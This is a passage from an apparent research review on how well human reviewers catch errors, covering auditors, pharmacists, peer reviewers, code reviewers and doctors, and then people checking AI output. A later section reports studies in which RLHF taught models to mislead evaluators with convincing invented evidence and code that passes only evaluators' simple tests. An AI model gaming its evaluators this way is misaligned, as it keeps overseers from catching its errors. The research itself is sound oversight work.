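In 1994, Robert Ramsay found that audit seniors were better than managers at detecting mechanical errors, while managers were better at detecting conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, compared staff auditors with the seniors who would normally review them. The staff auditors were more accurate on mechanical errors, and the seniors were more accurate on conceptual ones. The two experiments suggest that auditors look more for conceptual errors, and less for mechanical ones, as they become more senior.

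Harding and Trotman also combined the results of pairs of reviewers. A staff auditor and a senior did better than two seniors or two staff auditors. So a second reviewer of a different rank may add more than one of the same rank, even if the second reviewer is the junior.

Neither study shows why senior people miss arithmetic errors. They may think checking arithmetic is beneath them, trust that someone has already done it, or be out of practice. *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development* (Carrasco, 2016) provides some evidence that practice matters. Accounting students in the experiment reviewed workpapers that contained planted errors. Those who had first prepared similar work found more of the mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed. The students also found more errors when a high-ranking auditor was in the room, especially if they had prepared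 similar work first.

Carrasco's research concerned audit firms that send their basic tasks to service centers, which leaves new auditors with less practice at the work they will later review. Her participants were students, and the experiment did not test how long the benefit of practice lasts. But the same worry applies to any office where a machine does the basic work and people only check it.

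In an experiment by Bamber and Ramsay with 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm, reviewers who looked for only one type of error took longer on average and made more mistakes than those who looked for everything. The experiment tested a division of work that professional guidance once recommended, in which seniors look only for mechanical errors and managers only for conceptual ones. This might be expected to save time if each rank is better at one type. One possible reason it didn't is that a reviewer has to understand the whole file to find either type, so a narrower instruction saves little reading.

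### How many errors auditors find

According to Gold and colleagues, audit reviewers rarely find more than half of the planted errors even in highly simplified experiments, and they find fewer than half in somewhat more realistic ones.

The most favorable figure from these experiments is 75%, for reviewers who specialize in the client's industry and are looking for errors common in that industry. It comes from *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002). Seniors there again found more of the mechanical errors and managers more of the conceptual ones, but only when they worked within their own industry. Outside it, auditors of both ranks were ineffective. This counts against the idea that a good reviewer can check anything, since these were experienced auditors reading ordinary audit files.

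Firms use several layers of review, so fewer than half of the errors may reach the client even if one reviewer detects only 50% of them. If a senior and a manager each find half of the errors independently, a quarter escape both. If the manager's misses are highly dependent on the senior's, as defined by the formulas in section 2, the manager misses 75% of what the senior missed and 37.5% of the errors escape.

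Owhoso and colleagues compared real teams, in which a senior and then a manager reviewed the same file, with "nominal" teams, which combined the results of a senior and a manager who had worked separately. Within their specialism, the real teams did as well as the nominal teams at finding conceptual errors but worse at finding mechanical ones. Outside their specialism, they did worse at finding both. So two people who review in sequence can find fewer errors than a similar pair working separately. A manager who knows that a senior has already reviewed the file may check less carefully for mechanical errors and, in an unfamiliar industry, for conceptual errors too.

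Auditors don't seem to know how much they miss. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that both staff and senior auditors were overconfident in their judgements about errors, to about the same degree for mechanical and conceptual errors. An overconfident reviewer is likely to stop too soon, and a firm can't easily use its reviewers' confidence to decide which files need another look.

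An error that someone notices can still go uncorrected if that person doesn't report it. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors in Germany to imagine finding a serious error in a file after the review was over. The auditors were more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's, and more willing to report in an office that treated errors as something to learn from than in one that looked for someone to blame. Both differences appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones, and the reluctance to report a colleague appeared only in the blaming office. Because the scenario was hypothetical, auditors may be less forthcoming when a real colleague is involved.

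### Whether the author's name matters

A supervisor usually knows whose work he is reading. Tan and Jamal (2001), in *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, tested whether this affects his judgement, using managers and seniors who already worked together. Their firms had classified each manager and senior as outstanding or average. Each manager rated the quality of memos by two of his own seniors, one outstanding and one average, and later rated the same memos again without the names.

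Average managers rated the outstanding seniors' memos higher only when the memos showed the seniors' names. Outstanding managers did not show this effect.

The average managers thought a memo was better after learning that a good senior had written it. Without the names, they either found the memos about equally good or couldn't tell the difference. Letting the writer's name change their view of the memo is harder to defend than spending less time checking someone with a good record, which is reasonable and which the search model in section 2 recommends.

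The experiment measured ratings, not errors caught, so it doesn't show that a good reputation helps errors escape notice. The managers also always saw the names first, so their second ratings may have differed for other reasons. Still, a supervisor could plausibly miss a junior's error because she has been right for two years and her work gets a more generous reading.

### Pharmacists and technicians

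Pharmacists catch a much larger share of errors than auditors do, at least in simulations. In studies that Pharmacy Times (2003) describes, researchers planted errors in simulated orders and medication carts, and an independent double check found 93% to 97% of them. This must be partly because the task is easier. A pharmacist can often compare a tablet with a prescription and see whether they match, while an audit manager has to decide whether a junior did enough work.

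The check also has to be independent, and that independence is easily lost. In an example from Pharmacy Times, a colleague asks a pharmacist to check a prescription "for 10 mg of Zyrtec" (an allergy drug). The pharmacist now expects to read 10 mg of Zyrtec and may see it even if the prescription is for something else. The article recommends that two people calculate a dose separately and then compare answers.

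Checkers catch a smaller share of errors in daily practice. At one teaching hospital, observers watched technicians fill 140,755 doses over seven months and found errors in 3.6% of them. The pharmacists who routinely checked the technicians' work caught 79% of these errors and missed the rest, which affected about 0.75% of all doses. A panel of physicians judged that nearly a quarter of the missed errors could have harmed a patient. Nobody planted these errors, but the researchers had a separate count of them from the observers. Hospitals' discrepancy rates lack such a count.

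The 79% is not comparable with the accuracy rates in *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication cassettes* (Ambrose, Saya and colleagues, 2002), which are shares of all checks, most of them presumably on correct doses. In that study, pharmacists and specially trained technicians at two Los Angeles hospitals checked drugs that other technicians had prepared. The pharmacists were 99.52% accurate and the technicians 99.89%. A checker who approved every dose would be 99.5% accurate if one dose in 200 were wrong.

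The table shows what the two accuracy figures would mean at different error rates, assuming no false alarms.

| Error rate before the check | Pharmacists' detection rate | Technicians' detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 87% | 97% |
| 1% | 52% | 89% |
| 0.6% | 20% | 82% |

Whatever the error rate was, the pharmacists made about four times as many checking mistakes per dose as the technicians. The staff auditors were likewise better than their seniors at finding mechanical errors. But the pharmacy comparison favors the technicians, because nearly all of those counted had passed a training program and a series of audits that required at least 99.8% accuracy, while the pharmacists were the hospitals' ordinary checkers.

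Pharmacists do far worse when each prescription is correct by itself but the combination is dangerous. Drug Topics describes a test in which the Chicago Tribune presented pharmacies with pairs of prescriptions for drugs that interact dangerously. Two professors who helped choose the five pairs called the life-threatening ones "no-brainers". The pharmacies missed the problem 52% of the time.

In the Tribune's test, unlike the simulations, the pharmacists didn't know they were being tested, were serving customers, and had to consider two prescriptions together instead of just matching a label to an order. We can't say how much each difference contributes to the gap between 48% and 95%. But the Tribune's figure is more relevant to a patient who collects two prescriptions on a busy day.

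People may also skip most of a required second check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians prepared and gave an opioid in a simulation with planted hazards. They knew it was a safety exercise. Only 55% noticed that the drug was wrong in strength or form, 55% noticed a documented allergy, 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record, and 63% noticed that a drug had expired. The double check was supposed to cover seven items, but the median participant checked only one. Slightly under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% checked any of the others. Here too, the professions differed, with physicians more likely to spot the allergy and nurses and assistants more likely to check the expiry date.

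### Flawed manuscripts and insecure code

Scientists who review papers for journals judge finished work by reading it, with little chance to go back to the data, and editors have been willing to test them. But reviewers don't supervise the authors, who may be more eminent than they are.

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about a migraine treatment and planted ten major errors and 13 minor ones in it. The 203 reviewers who assessed it for an emergency medicine journal identified about a third of the major errors on average. Those who recommended rejecting the paper identified 39% of them, and those who recommended accepting it identified 17%. Two-thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

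*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger experiment with 607 reviewers for the British Medical Journal. The reviewers reported an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first of three papers.

These rates may understate how many errors the reviewers noticed. A reviewer who finds that the patients weren't properly randomized has enough reason to reject the paper and may not bother to list eight more faults. One serious error may be enough for an editor who only has to decide whether to publish, but an audit manager or a senior engineer has to get the work fixed, so each missed error matters.

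Reviewers differ a lot in ability. In a related study, Callaham and colleagues found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as those rated poorly. How often reviewers recommended acceptance was a poor guide to how many flaws they could find. If the same is true of radiologists, those in section 4 who recorded far more disagreements with residents than others did were not necessarily better at finding errors.

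Software developers review each other's code before it goes into use, but security flaws are hard to catch this way because the program seems to work. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, so they may have found more partly because they were quicker to flag code as a problem.

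Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, studied one well-known flaw, in which a program accepts whatever a user types without checking it. This can let an attacker send commands to the database. Of the 146 participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Many found the flaw only after the researchers warned them that it was there, and another 60 (41%) couldn't find it even then.

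The warning separates two reasons for missing an error. The developers who found the flaw after the warning knew enough to recognize it but hadn't been looking for it. More time or a better prompt might have helped them. For the other 60, the flaw was probably the kind of error described in section 2, which a reviewer can't see however long they look.

### Judging someone else's diagnosis

In most of these experiments, the reviewer looks for mistakes in a long piece of work. Reviewers of AI output often have a task that looks simpler, accepting or rejecting a single suggestion. Medical researchers have studied this task by giving doctors a written case and a diagnosis that may be wrong. In these studies residents judge the suggestions, whereas in sections 3 and 4 someone else checks the residents' work.

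van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012), in *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents*, gave 24 residents six cases, three with a correct suggestion and three with a wrong one. The residents accepted 74% of the correct suggestions but rejected only 47% of the wrong ones. They had equal experience with both sets of diseases. A resident who tossed a coin would have rejected half of the wrong suggestions.

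That doesn't prove that the suggestions misled anyone, because no group saw the cases without them. In a follow-up by most of the same researchers, *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), 38 residents judged eight suggested diagnoses, four correct and four wrong, with 75 seconds for each case. For comparison, 15 similar participants in a pilot had diagnosed the same cases without suggestions, under the same time limit.

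| | Cases paired with correct suggestions | Cases paired with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis without a suggestion (pilot) | 70% | 82% |
| Correct decision to accept or reject the suggestion | 80% | 59% |

The pilot participants got 82% of the second set right by themselves, yet the residents rejected the wrong suggestions for the same cases only 59% of the time. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis ought to be easier than finding the right one, since a doctor can see that a diagnosis doesn't fit without knowing what does. So the wrong suggestions probably did mislead some residents who could have diagnosed the case themselves. (The paper's discussion puts acceptance of wrong suggestions at 52%, but its reported scores imply 41%, the figure behind the table.)

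The correct suggestions seem to have helped by about ten percentage points, and the wrong ones seem to have hurt by about 23. If these rough figures held in general, suggestions would improve residents' decisions overall whenever more than about 70% of the suggestions were correct. Doctors would then be right to use a source that is correct 95% of the time, even though they would miss many of its errors.

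The follow-up mainly tested whether a run of correct suggestions makes doctors less vigilant. Half of the residents saw the four correct suggestions first, and the other half saw the four wrong ones first. Those who saw the correct suggestions first accepted 37% of the wrong ones, compared with 46% among those who started with the wrong ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Judging by the paper's standard errors, a run of four correct suggestions is unlikely to have raised acceptance of wrong ones by more than about seven percentage points.

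This seems to conflict with the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found in people watching a reliable cockpit computer, but the designs differ so much that both results could be right:

- The residents saw four correct suggestions, whereas complacency in the flight simulation took about 20 minutes of continuous monitoring to become substantial.
- The residents had nothing else to do, whereas complacency in the flight simulation appeared only when people had other tasks.
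- Nobody told the residents which suggestions had been correct. They could learn that the source was reliable only by working out the cases, and they misjudged a fifth of the correct suggestions.
- A resident had to give an answer on every case. The people in the simulation could miss a fault by doing nothing.

A clinic that uses a diagnostic program for a year looks more like the flight simulation on the first two points but more like the residents' task on the last, so we can't tell from either experiment what would happen there.

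Another experiment, reported in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022), found no harm from suggesting a wrong diagnosis. The researchers wrote six fictional letters in which a family doctor refers a patient to the emergency department. The participants were medical students on clinical rotations, whom the paper calls interns. Each read two letters that gave only the main complaint, two that suggested the correct diagnosis and two that suggested a wrong one. They then wrote down the diagnosis they thought most likely.

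| | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score (1 = correct) | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Alternative diagnoses considered | 1.85 | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| Seconds per case | 120 | 134 | 140 |

The differences in accuracy and time were not significant, but the students considered fewer alternatives when the letter contained a suggestion, whether correct or wrong. That could do harm later, because a doctor who did not consider an alternative at first is slower to think of it when the patient fails to improve.

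Staal and colleagues suggest that beginners resist a wrong suggestion better than experienced doctors do because they reason more deliberately. The form of the question may matter more. Their students had to produce a diagnosis, while the residents only had to agree or disagree. Producing a diagnosis requires working through the case, which makes the task more like an independent check. The students also took about two minutes per case, while the residents had 75 seconds.

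There are also more mundane explanations. Without a suggestion, the students diagnosed fewer than half of the cases correctly, so a wrong suggestion had fewer correct answers to change. The main analysis included only 39 students and could easily have missed a ten-point drop in accuracy. In one case, all 12 students without a suggestion correctly diagnosed heart failure, but only 11 of the 16 who read that diagnosis in the letter did so. This difference is probably noise, and it shows that six cases are too few to settle much.

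### Which errors reviewers miss

The table sorts the results by type of error. A mechanical slip is a wrong number, drug or label. Wrong reasoning includes a wrong diagnosis, a dangerous combination of drugs, a drug given despite a recorded allergy, and a conclusion that the results don't support. The flaw in Braz and colleagues' code counts as an omission, because the programmer left out a check. The only figure for false source data comes from the wristband that didn't match the record. The last column holds rates that combine several types of error. Blank cells mean none of these studies measured a rate.

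| Reviewers | Mechanical slips | Wrong reasoning | Omissions | False source data | Mixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | | | | | rarely above 50% |
| Pharmacists | 79% (real errors) | 48% | | | 93–97% |
| Staff giving an opioid | 55–63% | 55% | | 60% | |
| Residents judging diagnoses | | 47–59% | | | |
| Journal reviewers | | 32% | | | about 30% |
| Developers | | | 59% (after a warning) | | |

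Rates in different rows aren't comparable, because a wrong tablet is easier to see than a badly designed study. In the pharmacists' row, reviewers missed wrong reasoning more often than slips, but the two rates come from very different tests.

The columns with the fewest entries matter most when a supervisor sees only a summary. An omission is harder to plant than a wrong number, because the experimenter has to remove something and still leave the reviewer a fair way to notice that it is gone. A fair test would have to let reviewers go back to the patient, the client or the raw data, and count how many do.

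## Experiments in which people review AI output with known errors

Section 5's method also works for AI output. Alternatively, experimenters can ask an AI system questions whose answers they know and see whether people notice its wrong answers. The system makes these errors itself, so there is less reason to worry that they are unlike real ones.

### AI-drafted messages to patients

More than 100 American health systems use generative AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch the errors in such drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

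- One had a typo in the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a test in which 20 doctors from 13 clinical sites reviewed four AI-drafted replies that contained errors. At most seven doctors (35%) caught any given error, and only five caught the one involving a child. One doctor corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one message with an error.

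Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful review would count these doctors as careful.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Like the auditors in section 5, they don't seem to have known how much they had missed.

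All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the same problems when writing their own replies. Some may not have known the latest vaccination guidance. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by varying the share of faulty drafts.

That share was 22%, which is probably higher than in practice. In an earlier study of drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4, described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, 7.1% would have put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could have led to a death. These drafts usually didn't tell the patient urgently enough to get medical care, so the blood clot and the sick child were realistic tests. When errors are rarer, doctors may catch an even smaller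 share of them, although they may also read more carefully when the patient is real.

In the GPT-4 study, the replies doctors edited from a draft were also closer in length and content to the AI's drafts than to replies doctors wrote themselves. So a draft influences what the doctor sends, and probably also what the doctor leaves out.

Newer drafts still need checking. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. The AI drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers measured how closely the drafts matched what doctors would write, not how many of the inaccuracies a doctor would catch.

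### Wrong suggestions about a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial that compared doctors exposed to erroneous recommendations from a language model with doctors who got error-free ones. All of them had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model. This design isolates the harm done by the errors, but it can't show whether doctors would be better off without the model, because doctors working alone also make mistakes.

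Dratsch and colleagues compared how the same people responded to right and wrong advice. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the product up. Its first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

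| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, all three groups of radiologists did about equally well, and the difference in skill appeared only when the suggestions were wrong. A department that judged its radiologists by their accuracy when the software was right might therefore conclude that beginners review as well as veterans.

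These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without any suggestions, so some of the gap may reflect help from right suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals did measure accuracy without AI advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline, and that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure presumably refers to the odds, since a probability that starts above 10% can't rise tenfold.

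The same review reports that explanations from the AI system don't consistently help doctors notice wrong suggestions, and sometimes make doctors trust wrong recommendations more. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most earlier research scored the models' diagnoses and neglected how their explanations affect the doctor.

People who know the least about a subject have the most to gain from AI advice but may also be the worst at checking it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from newer models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. When the models' output was biased, much of the benefit disappeared.

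Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work on up to six difficult cases. Half the doctors had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, although this came from only three runs with a prompt the researchers had refined. The researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial didn't measure how often doctors catch them. But the doctors evidently didn't get, or didn't accept, much of what GPT-4 could have told them.

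*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance. It also notes that most randomized evidence comes from written cases. In such cases, a doctor who suspects something is missing can't ask the patient.

Similar results are common outside medicine. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination typically did worse than the AI by itself. So a reviewer who can't tell good AI output from bad may do harm by changing it.

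### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues studied how people review AI answers on subjects they know little about. For their first experiment, they recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had already tested an AI model on the questions, and they chose each person's four so that the model had answered exactly three correctly. They told participants only that the AI was usually but not always right.

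Participants gave their best guess, questioned the model, and then answered again. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and weren't allowed to look anything up. Half of them first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, although the paper also refers to a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%. But they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time.

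Participants lost more right answers by doubting the model than they gained. Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right answer to it. In the other 576 cases, where the model was right, participants failed to choose its answer about 100 times, though some of them may only have been undecided, because a 50–50 answer counted as wrong.

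Even the 38% overstates how well people detected errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had answered wrongly beforehand but gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, seems to have given the opposite of the intended answer, or learned nothing useful from the conversation. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the model's wrong answers, in which people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies.

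Reviewers can find errors by looking for contradictions only if the model contradicts itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would probably fail against a model that was competently deceptive or consistently mistaken.

They also tested whether GPT-3.5 could learn from the participants' questioning. They showed it each participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. Imitating one participant, who had particularly long conversations, raised its score to 85%. The researchers think the long exchanges mainly gave the model more chances to reconsider, so this may not be a new way of finding errors.

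People who read arguments for both answers deferred less to the model. The average shift in this group would take someone from 50% to about 74% confidence in the model's answer, compared with 83% in the other group. Those who read the arguments were significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Overall, they scored 73% and the other group 69%, and the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. On average, their stated probabilities were further from the truth than the other group's, partly because the model was right three times in four and they trusted it less.

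Telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference. But the bonus depended on whether an AI system could improve by imitating them, so it rewarded correct answers only indirectly.

### Twenty minutes of online research

Seven minutes without a search engine is arguably not a fair chance to check an answer. For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered similar subjects, with surgery as the medical topic. Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched online without using other AI systems. They spent about 20 minutes on each question, or about 16 hours per person in total. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also got a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written.

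| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People who saw its answer and did research | 74% |
| People who also had its list of points to check | 73% |
| Ten people who did research without any AI help | 73% |

The small group without AI help varied much more than the others. Two of its ten members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer first may pull both strong and weak participants toward its level of accuracy. Ten people are too few to establish this, and they were recruited separately instead of being assigned at random.

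Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. For example, one question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and GPT-4 went through the sentence piece by piece. Someone who looks up one word and finds that GPT-4 translated it correctly might start to trust the rest of the answer too.

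Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was wrong on questions where the most accessible sources are misleading, so even an unbiased person searching the web could be misled. The rise in confidence is consistent with both explanations, because all 106 people had seen GPT-4's answer before they started searching.

The list of points to check didn't help. People who had it were just as ready to accept GPT-4's wrong answers, but less ready to accept its right ones. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert's research. In the first wave, the group with the list did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, in which participants earned an extra $15 for most correct answers, but that wave had only 39 people.

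### A team that beats both of its members

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment (section 1) did better with an unreliable AI assistant than they or the assistant did alone. They may have been good at spotting its mistakes, but they could have gotten the same result without spotting any.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions for certain, and a model gets 70% right, both on the questions she knows and on the rest. If she uses her own answers for the questions she knows and the model's for the others, she scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. She beats the model by six percentage points without evaluating any of its answers. Her advantage disappears if a better model correctly answers every question she knows.

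Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy when they reanalyzed the data. On factual questions, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached the wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had exposed the assistant's errors, one might expect longer conversations to lead to better answers.

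This evidence is indirect. People probably ask more about hard questions and are also more likely to get them wrong, so longer conversations could be associated with more errors even if asking questions helped. The pattern also didn't appear in the experiment's reading comprehension task, where people working with the assistant also did well. The reanalysis is a good reason to doubt that Bowman's participants were skilled at finding errors, but it isn't proof that they weren't.

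### Models trained to win approval

In the experiments described so far, the AI systems' errors stayed the same, but training can change which errors a system makes. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to score well with the reward model. If the raters miss some types of error, the first model could learn to make those errors rather than to make fewer errors overall.

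In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with seven billion parameters. Llama 2 answered two-choice questions about long texts and argued for its answers. DeepSeek-Coder wrote short programs. The researchers then paid people to judge the outputs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students who could program in Python had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

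The training hardly improved accuracy, but it made evaluators accept more of the models' wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. The table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
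| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time as before, using the full three minutes on questions both times and slightly longer on the later programs. But Llama 2's arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,500 to 4,000 words), too long to read in three minutes, so evaluators could check only parts of them.

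The programs had become harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running them with a few simple tests. Training had also rewarded programs for passing simple tests, specifically the two easiest for each problem. In one example, the model's earlier program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests and its later program passed only 27%, but the later program passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the earlier one failed.

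Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original study's training was too flawed to show what RLHF normally does. The reward models weren't given the texts that the questions were about, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. Llama 2 was given only the beginning of each text, which lacked the information needed for about 87% of the questions, according to a check with GPT-4o. Training under these conditions can make a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. The training code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

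The critics repeated the training for the questions with the general reward model, giving both models the full texts, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They acknowledge in their article on ICLR Blogposts that they tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the experiments with human evaluators. They still consider the underlying risk plausible.

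In a reply included in a version of the critique on LessWrong, Wen and colleagues say that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, although the leading labs might have enough computing power to avoid it. They withheld the texts from the reward model to imitate human judges who don't have time to check long documents.

The critics are right that the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, and the original paper didn't mention these limitations. Still, the same kinds of people, judging answers to the same questions in about the same time, caught fewer errors when the errors looked more convincing. The detection rate therefore depends partly on how convincing the work looks, so a rate measured on one AI system may not hold for the next.

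### Are people worse at checking AI than at checking juniors?

The table shows how often reviewers in these experiments caught a wrong AI output. For the radiologists, it gives the share of images they rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion.

| Reviewers | AI system | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors (Biro) | Generative AI drafts | At most 35% for each error |
| Radiologists (Dratsch) | Invented product | 20–46% |
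| Non-experts questioning a model (Recchia) | GPT-3.5 | 38% |
| Readers with three minutes (Wen and colleagues) | Llama 2, before and after RLHF | 53–59%, then 30–35% |
| Programming students (Wen) | DeepSeek-Coder, before and after RLHF | 70%, then 52% |

Most of these rates are lower than those for human work in section 5, but this doesn't show that people are worse at checking AI. The misspelled drug name is probably the closest match in error type. At most 35% of the doctors in Biro's study corrected it, while pharmacists caught 79% of technicians' errors in filling doses. But the pharmacists were comparing a drug with an order, which is their job, while the doctors had to notice one wrong word in a paragraph about something else.

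The results for wrong diagnoses aren't fairly comparable either. The residents in section 5 rejected 47% to 59% of the wrong suggestions, but they only had to accept or reject each one, so random guessing would have rejected about 50%. Dratsch's radiologists had to choose a rating from a scale with several categories, which is harder to get right by guessing. The code reviews also differed, because Wen's students had to decide whether a whole program worked, while the developers in section 5 were looking for one particular security flaw.

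The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also old. All date from 2023 or earlier, and by December 2026 the leading models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A person who accepted all of a newer model's answers to questions like Recchia's would probably score well above 75%. But the remaining mistakes are likely to be on harder questions, and the model is less likely to reveal them by contradicting itself. These experiments don't show whether people would catch more or less than 38% of these mistakes.

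In a fair comparison, the same supervisors would review work by an AI system and by human juniors on the same kinds of cases, and could check both in the same way. Section 7 describes a study that did this with physicians.

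## Physicians overseeing an AI system and junior clinicians under the same rules

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had the same doctors supervise an AI system and two groups of human clinicians. The AI was a version of AMIE, a Google research chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms. One human group was 20 primary care doctors early in their careers. The other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who aren't doctors but can diagnose and treat many conditions, often under a doctor's supervision.

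Actors played patients in 60 written scenarios. They went through each scenario three times by text chat, once with the AI and once with a member of each human group. The interviewer, human or AI, could ask questions but was not supposed to offer a diagnosis or advice. Afterwards the interviewer wrote a note with the most likely diagnosis, some alternatives and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

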